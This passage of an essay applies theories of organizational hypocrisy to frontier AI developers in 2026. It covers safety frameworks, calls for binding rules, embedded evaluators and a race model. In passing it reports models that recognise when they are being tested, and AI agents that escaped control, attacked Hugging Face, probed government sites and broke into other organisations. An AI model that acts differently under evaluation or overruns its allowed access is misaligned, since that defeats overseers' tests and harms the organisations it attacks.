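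The July incidents look more like errors than means–ends decoupling. Test recognition is a better example of decoupling because it can mislead a developer that has done everything correctly. The incidents would look more like decoupling if agents kept escaping while the companies kept reporting that they had completed all the required checks.

### What the company can be blamed for

A developer that promised to run certain tests and ran them is not guilty of moral hypocrisy if the tests didn't work. Critics could say that OpenAI promised the superalignment project computing power and didn't deliver it, but this developer did what it promised and may have sincerely expected the tests to work. It may still be guilty of poor judgment or carelessness, and Hugging Face can reasonably complain about being attacked in either case.

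The charge of hypocrisy becomes plausible again once the developer knows that the tests are unreliable. It can keep its promise to run them while still claiming that good results mean a model is safe, which it no longer believes. It may also keep using tests it knows are uninformative because they are cheap and make it look responsible, in which case it is not taking its own norm seriously.

Whether a developer has misled people therefore depends on what it knew and what it told them. The charity's director for Asia knew that its figures made a failure look like a success. If he told donors that more toilets had made people healthier, he misled them, even if his staff had counted every toilet correctly. Similarly, an AI developer whose safety staff have warned that a model recognizes when it is being tested should say so when it publishes the scores.

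## Calling for binding rules while racing

A safety framework is a promise, so outsiders can at least ask whether the developer kept it. A company promises less when it calls for legislation. If it asks Congress to slow down every developer, it has not said that it will slow down alone, so it breaks no promise by releasing another model while it waits for the law. Many people still find this suspicious. Whether they should depends on why the company keeps releasing models while calling for rules, and there are at least five possible explanations.

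### Anthropic's record in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. The new version presents some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that would keep risk low if every developer adopted them. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

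Anthropic then called more forcefully for rules that would bind everyone. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions. That month, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. In his September essay, Amodei linked his proposal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from July.

Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps in that essay without waiting for others. It would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who check safety practices and report incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. The other two steps depend on rival companies, which would need an antitrust exemption to discuss limits, and on foreign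 governments.

Anthropic acted quickly on the evaluator pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and each company still chooses its own reviewers.

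METR published its findings in November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. The blogger adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators are getting the full access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

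On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that it would extend its training delay beyond January if it was unhappy with its progress on safety. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

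Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier, in its prospectus of 26 October. It listed the delay as a business risk and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches reports. It also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators but otherwise won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. The prospectus is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than an essay, because a company faces legal risk if it misleads investors.

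### Anthropic's lobbying and the industry's money

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that just before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with it. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

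In October Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, or possibly two days after the first report (the Tech Trenches chronology is unclear), an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state rules.

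By 30 November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. In the same essay he supported the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills by name, but Mowshowitz lists these as ways to hold back China. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, which would bind Anthropic itself.

Political spending shows a clearer split between the companies' leaders. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation was not strictly OpenAI's. Meta set up its own political groups to support state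 candidates friendly to the industry.

### OpenAI and its other rivals

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called for mandatory national safety rules six days later, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). When Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman agreed with him about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published a post asking every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if building it meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the post specifies no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

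OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training, deployment-focused reinforcement learning, on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

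That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In June OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share sale, but Altman signaled that the sale would not go ahead amid the growing safety risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Because OpenAI's filing is confidential, the public cannot compare it with Anthropic's prospectus.

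The other companies said less. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Musk backed no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

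On 29 September all five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside evaluation (also mentioned in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Google kept releasing models, putting out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Musk's company earns money from Anthropic's growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the company up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

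| Company | Talk | Decisions | Action | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 Sept: essay on pacing, linking to the July letter. 30 Nov: call for a legal speed limit | 24 Feb: drops pledge to pause. 12 Sept: evaluator pledge. 29 Sept: signs accord. 30 Nov: 14-day wait | 22 Sept: Opus 5.5. Oct: draft bill in Congress. 9 Nov: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Nov: delays pretraining | METR staff in place. Pretraining due in January. Prospectus lists delay as a risk |
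| OpenAI | 9 Sept: call for mandatory rules. 30 Nov: call for limits on superintelligence | Sept: evaluator pledge. 29 Sept: signs accord | Aug: partial training pause. 3 Sept: GPT-6 Astra. Late Sept: broader pause, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Full evaluator access in doubt. Return to training depends on its own judgment. No public prospectus |
| Google | Sept: Hassabis supports pacing | 29 Sept: signs accord | Mid-Oct to 18 Nov: four Gemini 4 models | Most recent of these releases two weeks old |
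| Meta | Sept: Zuckerberg implies no general slowdown is needed | 29 Sept: signs accord | Delays a Muse model | Committed to outside evaluation by the accord only |
| xAI | Sept: Musk agrees with Amodei | 29 Sept: signs accord | Sells computing power to Anthropic | Full capacity for Anthropic due this month |

### Whether the talk brought restraint

If the companies were *implementing* what they said, they should have followed their talk with restraint and with actions they would not otherwise have taken. The evaluators are the best example. Amodei made the pledge in September, METR's staff were inside Anthropic by mid-October, and METR published unwelcome findings in November. Anthropic had little reason to give outsiders this much access before it promised to. But the evaluators can only report what they see, so their access is evidence that Anthropic implemented its talk about openness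 rather than its talk about pace.

The training delay is more ambiguous. Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, probably after Amodei's essay, since the prospectus called the decision recent. But Anthropic also wanted to protect its model weights from theft, which it would have had reason to do without the essay. Amodei may have presented a delay that the security team needed anyway as an example for the industry, which would be closer to what Brunsson calls legitimation.

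OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it was acting on its call for mandatory rules. The first began before it made that call, and both followed incidents in which its agents had got out of control. A company that opposed all regulation might well have paused after its agents attacked another firm, if only to avoid lawsuits. Both pauses were also partial. The first covered one kind of training for two weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

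OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers don't want a model that ignores its limits either. OpenAI would have given better evidence that it does what it says if it had held back a model that customers wanted and that had passed its tests, to give outsiders more time to check it.

*Decoupling* would mean that the calls for rules had no effect on what the companies did. The release dates fit this reasonably well. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading, and nothing suggests that the essay changed either date. However, an essay published in September could hardly have affected a model that was nearly finished that month. The model whose training was about to begin is a fairer test, and Anthropic delayed it.

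Decoupling is clearer at xAI. In August 2025 the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule did not apply to coding models, according to Gallagher. Anthropic's evaluator pledge looks different because outsiders could see the company carrying it out.

*Compensation* implies that talk satisfies the people who want restraint, which makes restraint less likely. Anthropic's best-known critics were not satisfied. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, but Amodei proposes to go slightly slower. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days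 for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would add 360 to 540.

Politicians matter more for compensation than committed critics do. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules on 9 September and signed a voluntary accord 20 days later. If the accord convinced members of Congress that the companies were already dealing with the problem, it would have made a binding law less likely. The record does not show whether any of them reacted this way, and finding out would require evidence from votes, hearings or interviews.

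Comparing the companies can't show what their talk caused, because they differ in too many other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had just had to explain why their agents had broken into other organizations. The comparisons also conflict. Google talked less than Anthropic and released more models that autumn, which is the opposite of what we would expect from compensation. Meta spoke against a general slowdown but delayed a model, which fits compensation better.

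### An offer to slow down if everyone must

A company that calls for binding rules while racing may be consistent. It might race because its rivals are racing, and sincerely want a law that would make them all slow down together, just as someone can pay the current tax rate and still vote for a higher one.

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced and each can either slow down or race. The invented numbers below are how much each company values each outcome, counting both its profits and the chance of a catastrophe.

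| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 8 instead of 6 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if they both slowed down. Each company can therefore race and sincerely ask for a law against racing.

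A law that fines a company 3 for racing would solve the problem. If the other company slows down, racing would be worth 5 and slowing down 6. If the other company races, racing would be worth -1 and slowing down 0. Each company would therefore do best by slowing down, whatever the other does. A voluntary accord with no penalty would not change the original numbers, so both companies would keep racing after they signed it.

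The fine also has to be likely enough. If a company that races in secret has only a 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine is 1.5 rather than 3. Racing while the other company slows down is then worth 6.5, and both companies go back to racing. A fine of this size deters racing only if inspectors catch more than two thirds of violations.

Suppose that A is less worried about a catastrophe and values a shared slowdown at only 1. It will race today, just as the sincere company does, so an outsider who sees a company race before there is a law learns almost nothing about whether its offer is sincere. A would even gain from a law with a fine of 3, because B would slow down while A raced, paid the fine and got 5 instead of today's 2. But a fine of more than 7 would make A slow down too, leaving it with only 1. A company like this has a reason to support a weak law and lobby against a strict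 one, though it can safely call for a strict law in public if it expects the law to fail.

Real companies can also slow down partially. A developer that leads its rivals can give up part of its lead without falling behind, so a sincere company should do at least some of what it asks for before a law requires it. Waiting 14 days now and 60 to 90 days under a law fits this pattern, as does a six-week delay by a company that may be a few months ahead.

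An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which complicates the offer. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. If Chinese developers kept working, a 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and repeated delays could use up all of it. This may be why he wants export controls as well as the speed limit.

It's also unclear what Anthropic is offering. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. So he is offering to slow down if everyone must, but not to stop. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, the difficulty of getting others to agree is not his main reason for rejecting a pause.

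### What a sincere offer requires

A company that means its offer should support bills that would bind it, not only bills that would bind others. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts in its favor, although the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company of its size. Its draft federal bill counts against it, because the bill would have let the government act only when a disaster was imminent. Amodei's proposals in November were much stricter. Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may ask for more in public than it does in Congress. A bill that included the 60-day wait would force the company to either support or oppose that requirement.

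Others must also be able to verify the terms. METR's presence helps, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, as Tech Trenches points out, and the company decides when its security is good enough to begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, which would answer the objection if METR had the records and could publish its findings.

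OpenAI's framework shows why someone outside the company should settle such disputes. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, which seemed to call for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside readers found no ambiguity, but no independent body could rule on it before the model's release.

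Finally, the company has to show restraint once the condition is met. Nobody can test this yet, because Congress has not passed a speed limit and Trump has rejected the idea. SB 53 comes closest to a test, since it imposed the same duty on Anthropic and its main rivals. Anthropic responded by giving the state the thinner document. This is a bad sign but not a decisive one, because SB 53 did not require anyone to slow down, and lawyers commonly advise companies to make legal commitments narrower than voluntary ones.

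### Profit as the only demand that counts

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that outsiders should treat AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking companies. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers depend on investors and computing providers who expect large returns and won't fund a company that might refuse to sell the result. So even a developer that cares about safety has to act as if it wanted only profit, or it will lose its place at the frontier.

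Hermle and Leicht think investors' demands prevail whenever it matters, whereas in Brunsson's account an organization has to satisfy the demands of several groups at once. In their view, companies keep safety policies as long as they cost little, and such policies can even be profitable if they keep regulators away. They expected companies to drop these policies once they became inconvenient, and to support regulation in principle while resisting it or shaping it to suit themselves.

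Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. The thinner document for SB 53 and the draft bill's high threshold also fit the argument well.

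The speed limit might do the same. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that has just raised $81.3 billion can handle the inspections and the waiting more easily than one that is trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder whom Freedom Bunker quotes, complains that such rules let established companies decide who can join them. But the exemption for companies further behind protects most startups, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would put some burden on the leading developer too.

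Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. If his own estimate is roughly right, investors do not force the company to release everything as soon as it can. The founders' control of the votes may help explain why.

Hermle and Leicht's claim is more useful in its strong form, that a developer cannot afford serious restraint, and the Mythos delay weakens that claim. It does not weaken the more modest view that developers restrain themselves only as far as they can afford to. Someone who believes that profit explains everything could call the delay an investment in Anthropic's reputation, but almost any costly precaution could be described that way afterwards, and then nothing could count against the theory.

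The record is consistent with both that modest view and a sincere conditional offer. On either view, a company would race while its rivals do, drop promises that bind it alone, take small precautions, and welcome a law that applies to its competitors. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" could come from a company that wants everyone to slow down or from one that doesn't want to lose sales. We would expect the two kinds of company to act differently only if a law would cost them more than they gained by holding back their rivals. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might still support such a law, while one that cared only about profit would try to weaken it.

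## How talk and conduct change each other over time

Even if a company calls for rules only to hold back its rivals, its own words may later limit it. Employees can quote those words to their managers, and legislators can write them into law. Christensen and colleagues' main objection to Brunsson is that he treats talk as a substitute for action in the present and neglects how it can change action over the following years.

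Brunsson accepts that talk may gradually turn into action when hypocrisy is unstable, but he thinks hypocrisy is mostly stable. The dispute is therefore about how often talk changes conduct, which neither side has measured.

*Aspirational talk* means stating ideals that an organization does not yet meet. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen pointed out in 2013 that companies often phrase such ideals as if they already met them, to impress outsiders and motivate staff. This makes the talk look hypocritical from the start.

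To explain how talk could still have an effect, *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) draws on the philosopher John Austin, who observed that some utterances are themselves actions. Someone who says "I promise" under the right circumstances has made a promise, even if nobody acts on it afterwards. What follows from such an utterance depends largely on the listeners. When a company announces a recycling policy, for example, it has committed itself in public, but the effect on its waste depends on how staff, customers and campaigners respond.

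Christensen and colleagues set aside the question of whether the speaker is sincere, because sincerity is hard to establish and the statement can succeed either way. An executive who announces a policy for show may still give an employee grounds to ask for a budget for it.

Christensen and colleagues do not think a company's talk changes its conduct automatically. In their view, people have to take the stated ideals seriously and demand that the company act on them. They cite research on Shell, whose statements about sustainable development drew the oil company into talks with its critics and eventually led it to revise some of its practices. Chocolate makers such as Mars and Nestlé are a less encouraging case. They have said they support ending child slavery, but child labor still keeps West African cocoa cheap.

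If talk changes conduct only when critics apply pressure, the pressure alone may explain the change. To show that talk contributes, a researcher would have to find that equal pressure changes conduct more at companies that have made promises than at those that have not.

### Aspiration, deferment, evasion and re-narration

Christensen and colleagues describe four ways companies handle a gap between talk and action. Aspiration and deferment concern the future, while evasion and re-narration concern the past.

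In *aspiration*, a company describes itself as it hopes to become. Shell's ideal of "Net Zero Emissions" is an example, since it seems inconsistent with the company's existing business. In *deferment*, the company keeps the ideal but delays acting on it. When Nike ran a campaign with the slogan "Equality should have no boundaries", critics replied that it paid its own workers unequally. Nike gave million-dollar grants to promote equality in communities, and its chief executive promised to review the company's pay. These steps gave Nike more time but did not immediately make pay equal.

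*Evasion* means distancing the company from its past. The engineering company FLSmidth ran an asbestos mine in Cyprus from 1936 to 1986, and researchers found that it had never told its employees about the cancer risk. Managers answered that the company had obeyed the law of the time. *Re-narration* means retelling the company's past to support what it wants to do now. When critics attacked Nestlé in 2010 over palm oil and deforestation in Indonesia, it replied that it shared their concern and had recently committed to buying certified palm oil by 2015.

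xAI appears to have deferred its safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted mostly of placeholders, and a fuller version only in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher. OpenAI's Jason Kwon may have been re-narrating the company's promise of 20% of its computing power when he told senators that it had always been meant to cover safety work in general.

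The modes classify what companies say, and they overlap. Nestlé's reply, for instance, retold its past and made a promise about 2015. Christensen and colleagues believe that all four modes can lead to better conduct, because a company that makes excuses for missing an ideal has admitted that it ought to meet it. But if all four can, the typology does little to help outsiders predict which companies will improve.

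### Banks that took up their critics' language

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) tracked the promises banks made under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for lending to large projects such as dams, mines and power plants, over several years. In the early 2000s campaigners targeted four banks over the harm such projects did to local people and the environment. In June 2003 those four and six others launched the standard, which has ten broad principles for assessing and managing these risks. By May 2012, 77 institutions had adopted it.

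Adopting the standard was easy, and one campaigner said that a bank only had to issue a press release. Interviewees also described ways around the rules, such as inventing a milder risk category for a dangerous project or relabeling a project loan as ordinary corporate finance, which the standard did not cover.

Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews with 34 people, including bankers, campaigners and consultants, and collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. They coded the accounts that people gave of the standard and tracked how common each account was from year to year. Early on, the banks described the standard as a success that had spread quickly and protected their reputations, and they said every bank should join. The campaigners replied that banks were signing up for appearances and should do what they had promised.

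Over time a third account became more common, in which the banks discussed implementation, transparency and enforcement much as the campaigners did. They reported new internal policies and promised training and further reforms. Haack and colleagues conclude that indirectly admitting the gap led the banks to take corrective measures, and that organizational hypocrisy may be only temporary.

Their interviews suggest how this could work. Adopting the standard brought sustainability specialists into the banks, which is why one consultant called it a "Trojan horse". The specialists met resistance from colleagues who saw the rules as a threat to business, and some of them worked with outside campaigners. So even a bank that signed for show could end up employing people who wanted it to keep its promise. A frontier safety framework might have a similar effect if a developer has to hire people to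 run the tests it has promised. But such people can lose, as OpenAI's superalignment team did when it was not given the computing power it asked for, despite the public promise behind it.

The study gives clearer evidence of change in what the banks said than in what they did. Many of their new statements were in the future tense and left it unclear how the improvements would come about. Brunsson could reply that the banks had simply found better talk to satisfy their critics. Haack and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

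When the banks drafted a third version of the standard, BankTrack, a network of campaigning organizations that monitors banks, complained that they were still financing coal-fired power plants, tar sands and Arctic drilling. BankTrack has an interest in finding fault, but whether a bank lent money to a coal plant is a matter of fact.

Records of lending decisions would be better evidence than either side's statements, but even they might not be enough. One campaigning organization noted that a bank had financed 20 projects and declined 66 others, and that nobody knew whether these decisions had improved any environmental or social outcome.

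### A school that began to enforce its policy

*Recoupling* is sociologists' term for bringing daily work back into line with a neglected policy. Tim Hallett's 2010 study of a school found that it caused turmoil. According to the summary in *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), teachers and administrators were recoupling their work to official demands for accountability, and what those demands came to mean depended on how people in the school dealt with one another.

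*Inhabited Institutionalism*, an Encyclopedia.pub entry by Cleckner and Hallett, explains that tight coupling can create uncertainty and conflict. It can even threaten an organization's legitimacy if members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere. In the entry's example, an organization genuinely tries to carry out its diversity policy, but members of the dominant group may resent the policy as unfair, while members of underrepresented groups may find it inadequate.

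This fits Meyer and Rowan's view that decoupling prevents conflict. It also means that conflict inside a company doesn't show that its policy is a sham. Suppose an AI developer has treated safety reviews as a formality for years, and then gives the reviewers power to stop a release. Engineers will probably complain that the reviewers don't understand the product, and some reviewers will complain that they still have too little power. There would be less visible conflict if the company had kept the reviews a formality. Hallett's finding comes from a single school, though, so it shows that enforcement can cause turmoil, not that it usually does.

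### Two ways to close a gap

A company can close the gap between its words and its conduct by improving its conduct or by promising less. For example, a developer that promises to wait 90 days between finishing a model and releasing it, but waits only 30, could start waiting the full 90 days or reduce its promise to 30.

| | Promised wait (days) | Actual wait (days) | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
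| At the start | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Conduct rises to the words | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Words fall to the conduct | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both rise | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The company keeps its promise in both the second and third rows, but people who wanted a delay get one three times as long in the second. In the last row, the company has doubled its wait but looks as hypocritical as it did at the start because it has also promised more. Christensen and colleagues expect this to be common, since critics tend to ask for more once a company has met a goal. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of progress, and outsiders should look at what the company does.

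Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in both directions. The original 2023 version consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified level of capability. Gallagher, who works on a project that tracks such policies and is critical of the companies, still calls it the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

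The policy appears to have changed some of the company's conduct, such as leading it to release several models with expanded biological safeguards. It may have had more influence elsewhere, since the Seoul commitments drew partly on it and legislators later took the same approach. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice imposes similar obligations on the companies that sign it. A policy that one company wrote for itself thus helped shape its competitors' legal duties. Legislators might have regulated AI without voluntary frameworks, but they would probably have written different laws.

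Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities is also evidence that the pledge had force, because nobody would feel such pressure if the company could ignore its policy. According to Gallagher, a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. This is a weakness in the design, because the more a company would lose if a test found danger, the more reason it has to run tests that find none.

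In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic rebuilt the policy around documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Its leaders' main reason was the competition that Kaplan described.

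Gallagher partly agrees with them. She writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. But she wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, because laws like SB 53 make a company follow its framework without stopping it from weakening the framework when it becomes inconvenient. In American accounting, for example, an independent board writes the rules that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to set good standards now.

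Both the company and its critics have a point. If Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would not keep the pledge when it became expensive, withdrawing it was more honest than letting people keep relying on it. But a pledge to pause was useful mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing was expensive. If a company can withdraw such a pledge as that moment approaches, outsiders should trust its next one less.

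Anthropic showed more restraint than someone who read only the successive versions of its policy would have expected. By Amodei's account, it began holding back Mythos in the same month that it dropped the pledge, and in the autumn it delayed the pretraining of its next model. Neither step was the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

### Practices that nobody writes down

A company may prefer to show restraint without promising it. Desai argues in *Decoupling in a Different Way* (2026) that the usual theory of decoupling assumes outsiders cannot see what an organization does. When they can see it, the organization may keep up the practice but avoid writing a formal policy for it. This keeps expectations low and leaves the organization free to change or abandon the practice.

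Desai tested this on a nationwide panel of American law enforcement agencies, comparing their use of community policing with their formal policies on it. He predicted that agencies which used the practice more would be more likely to have a policy, and that this link would be weaker for agencies facing competing pressures, which needed more flexibility. The data supported both predictions, but he found no support for the idea that powerful stakeholders could get agencies to adopt policies more aggressively as the practice became more common.

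Police agencies are very different from AI developers, but Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly fits the pattern. It faced strong competing demands, and it presented the Mythos delay and the pretraining delay as its own decisions rather than as steps a policy required. The thinner document it wrote for SB 53 also fits, but Anthropic's 14-day rule does not, because the company announced it publicly and critics can now hold the company to it.

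Restraint is useful even when no written policy requires it, because a delay gives safety staff the same amount of time either way. But rivals deciding whether to slow down cannot count on it, and neither can the company's own safety staff, because a new chief executive could release the next model early without breaking a promise.

### Whether attacking hypocrisy makes companies quiet

If written promises invite accusations, critics may discourage companies from making them. Christensen and colleagues warn that organizations that fear being called hypocrites will avoid stating higher ideals. Fewer people will then support those ideals, and critics will have fewer inconsistencies to use as leverage.

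In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) made a related argument about companies that admit AI could cause human extinction. He imagines several companies that all say nobody should build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in most kinds of work) without regulation.

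- One company refuses to build it, and so is not a hypocrite at all.
- A company engaged in *reformative hypocrisy* builds AGI, says so openly, and uses its position to push for regulation.
- In *erosive hypocrisy*, the company also builds AGI openly but calls regulation hopeless, which weakens the norm it claims to believe in.
- In *dishonest hypocrisy*, the company either builds AGI in secret or calls for regulation in public while covertly undermining it.

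Critch thinks the reformative company may do more good than one that abstains from the dangerous activity, because it uses resources from that activity to reduce the danger. He argues that people who attack all of these companies alike create bad incentives, and that critics should reward honest efforts at reform. But he warns that bad forms of hypocrisy can pass for the reformative kind for long periods.

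Several readers of Critch's post objected that a company that follows the current rules while asking for better ones is not a hypocrite in any sense. This is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't solve the problem of telling the companies apart. Another reader asked what regulation such a company would be calling for, given that nobody knows how to build a safe AGI. This is a hard question for Critch's view, because if the only adequate rule for now would be a ban, a company that asks for something milder is not asking for what its own warning implies.

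The claim that criticism silences companies has only indirect support. The agencies Desai studied were slower to formalize their practices when they faced competing pressures, and the nonprofits Brandtner studied played down practices they had when outsiders rated them. Neither study concerns companies that warn about their own products. Anthropic kept warning about AI throughout 2026 despite frequent accusations of hypocrisy. It also could not have gone completely silent, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its risks.

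Public accusations may still make people defensive. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap* advises against exposing people's hypocrisy in public, because they tend to justify themselves when they lose status, and recommends speaking to them privately instead. That advice concerns individuals, but at the banks, public campaigns may have embarrassed some executives while strengthening the sustainability specialists who already agreed with the campaigners. A critic of an AI company could try to strengthen sympathetic employees in the same way by naming the particular promise the company missed and what it should do next, which gives those employees something to argue for.

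### Telling aspiration from deferment

A company working toward an ideal and one that is stalling can issue the same statement. They are easier to tell apart when the promise includes dated milestones, the names of those responsible, and consequences for missing the milestones.

Outsiders can notice a failure more easily when a promise has a date. Only because xAI had set a deadline for its framework could critics say it was six months late. OpenAI gave no date when it said it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards. This is reasonable, because a fixed date might push the company to resume too early, but it then needs to state what would make the safeguards adequate. Long promises also need milestones, which OpenAI's four-year superalignment promise lacked.

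A single missed date is weak evidence that a company is stalling, since research is hard to schedule. A company that sets a third date for the same milestone without explaining what went wrong deserves more suspicion.

A named owner is someone whose job includes delivering on the promise. Superalignment had two, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and still failed, so naming an owner is not enough. The owner also needs a budget or the power to stop something, and the company should have to appoint a successor when the owner leaves. The public did at least learn from Leike's departure that something was wrong.

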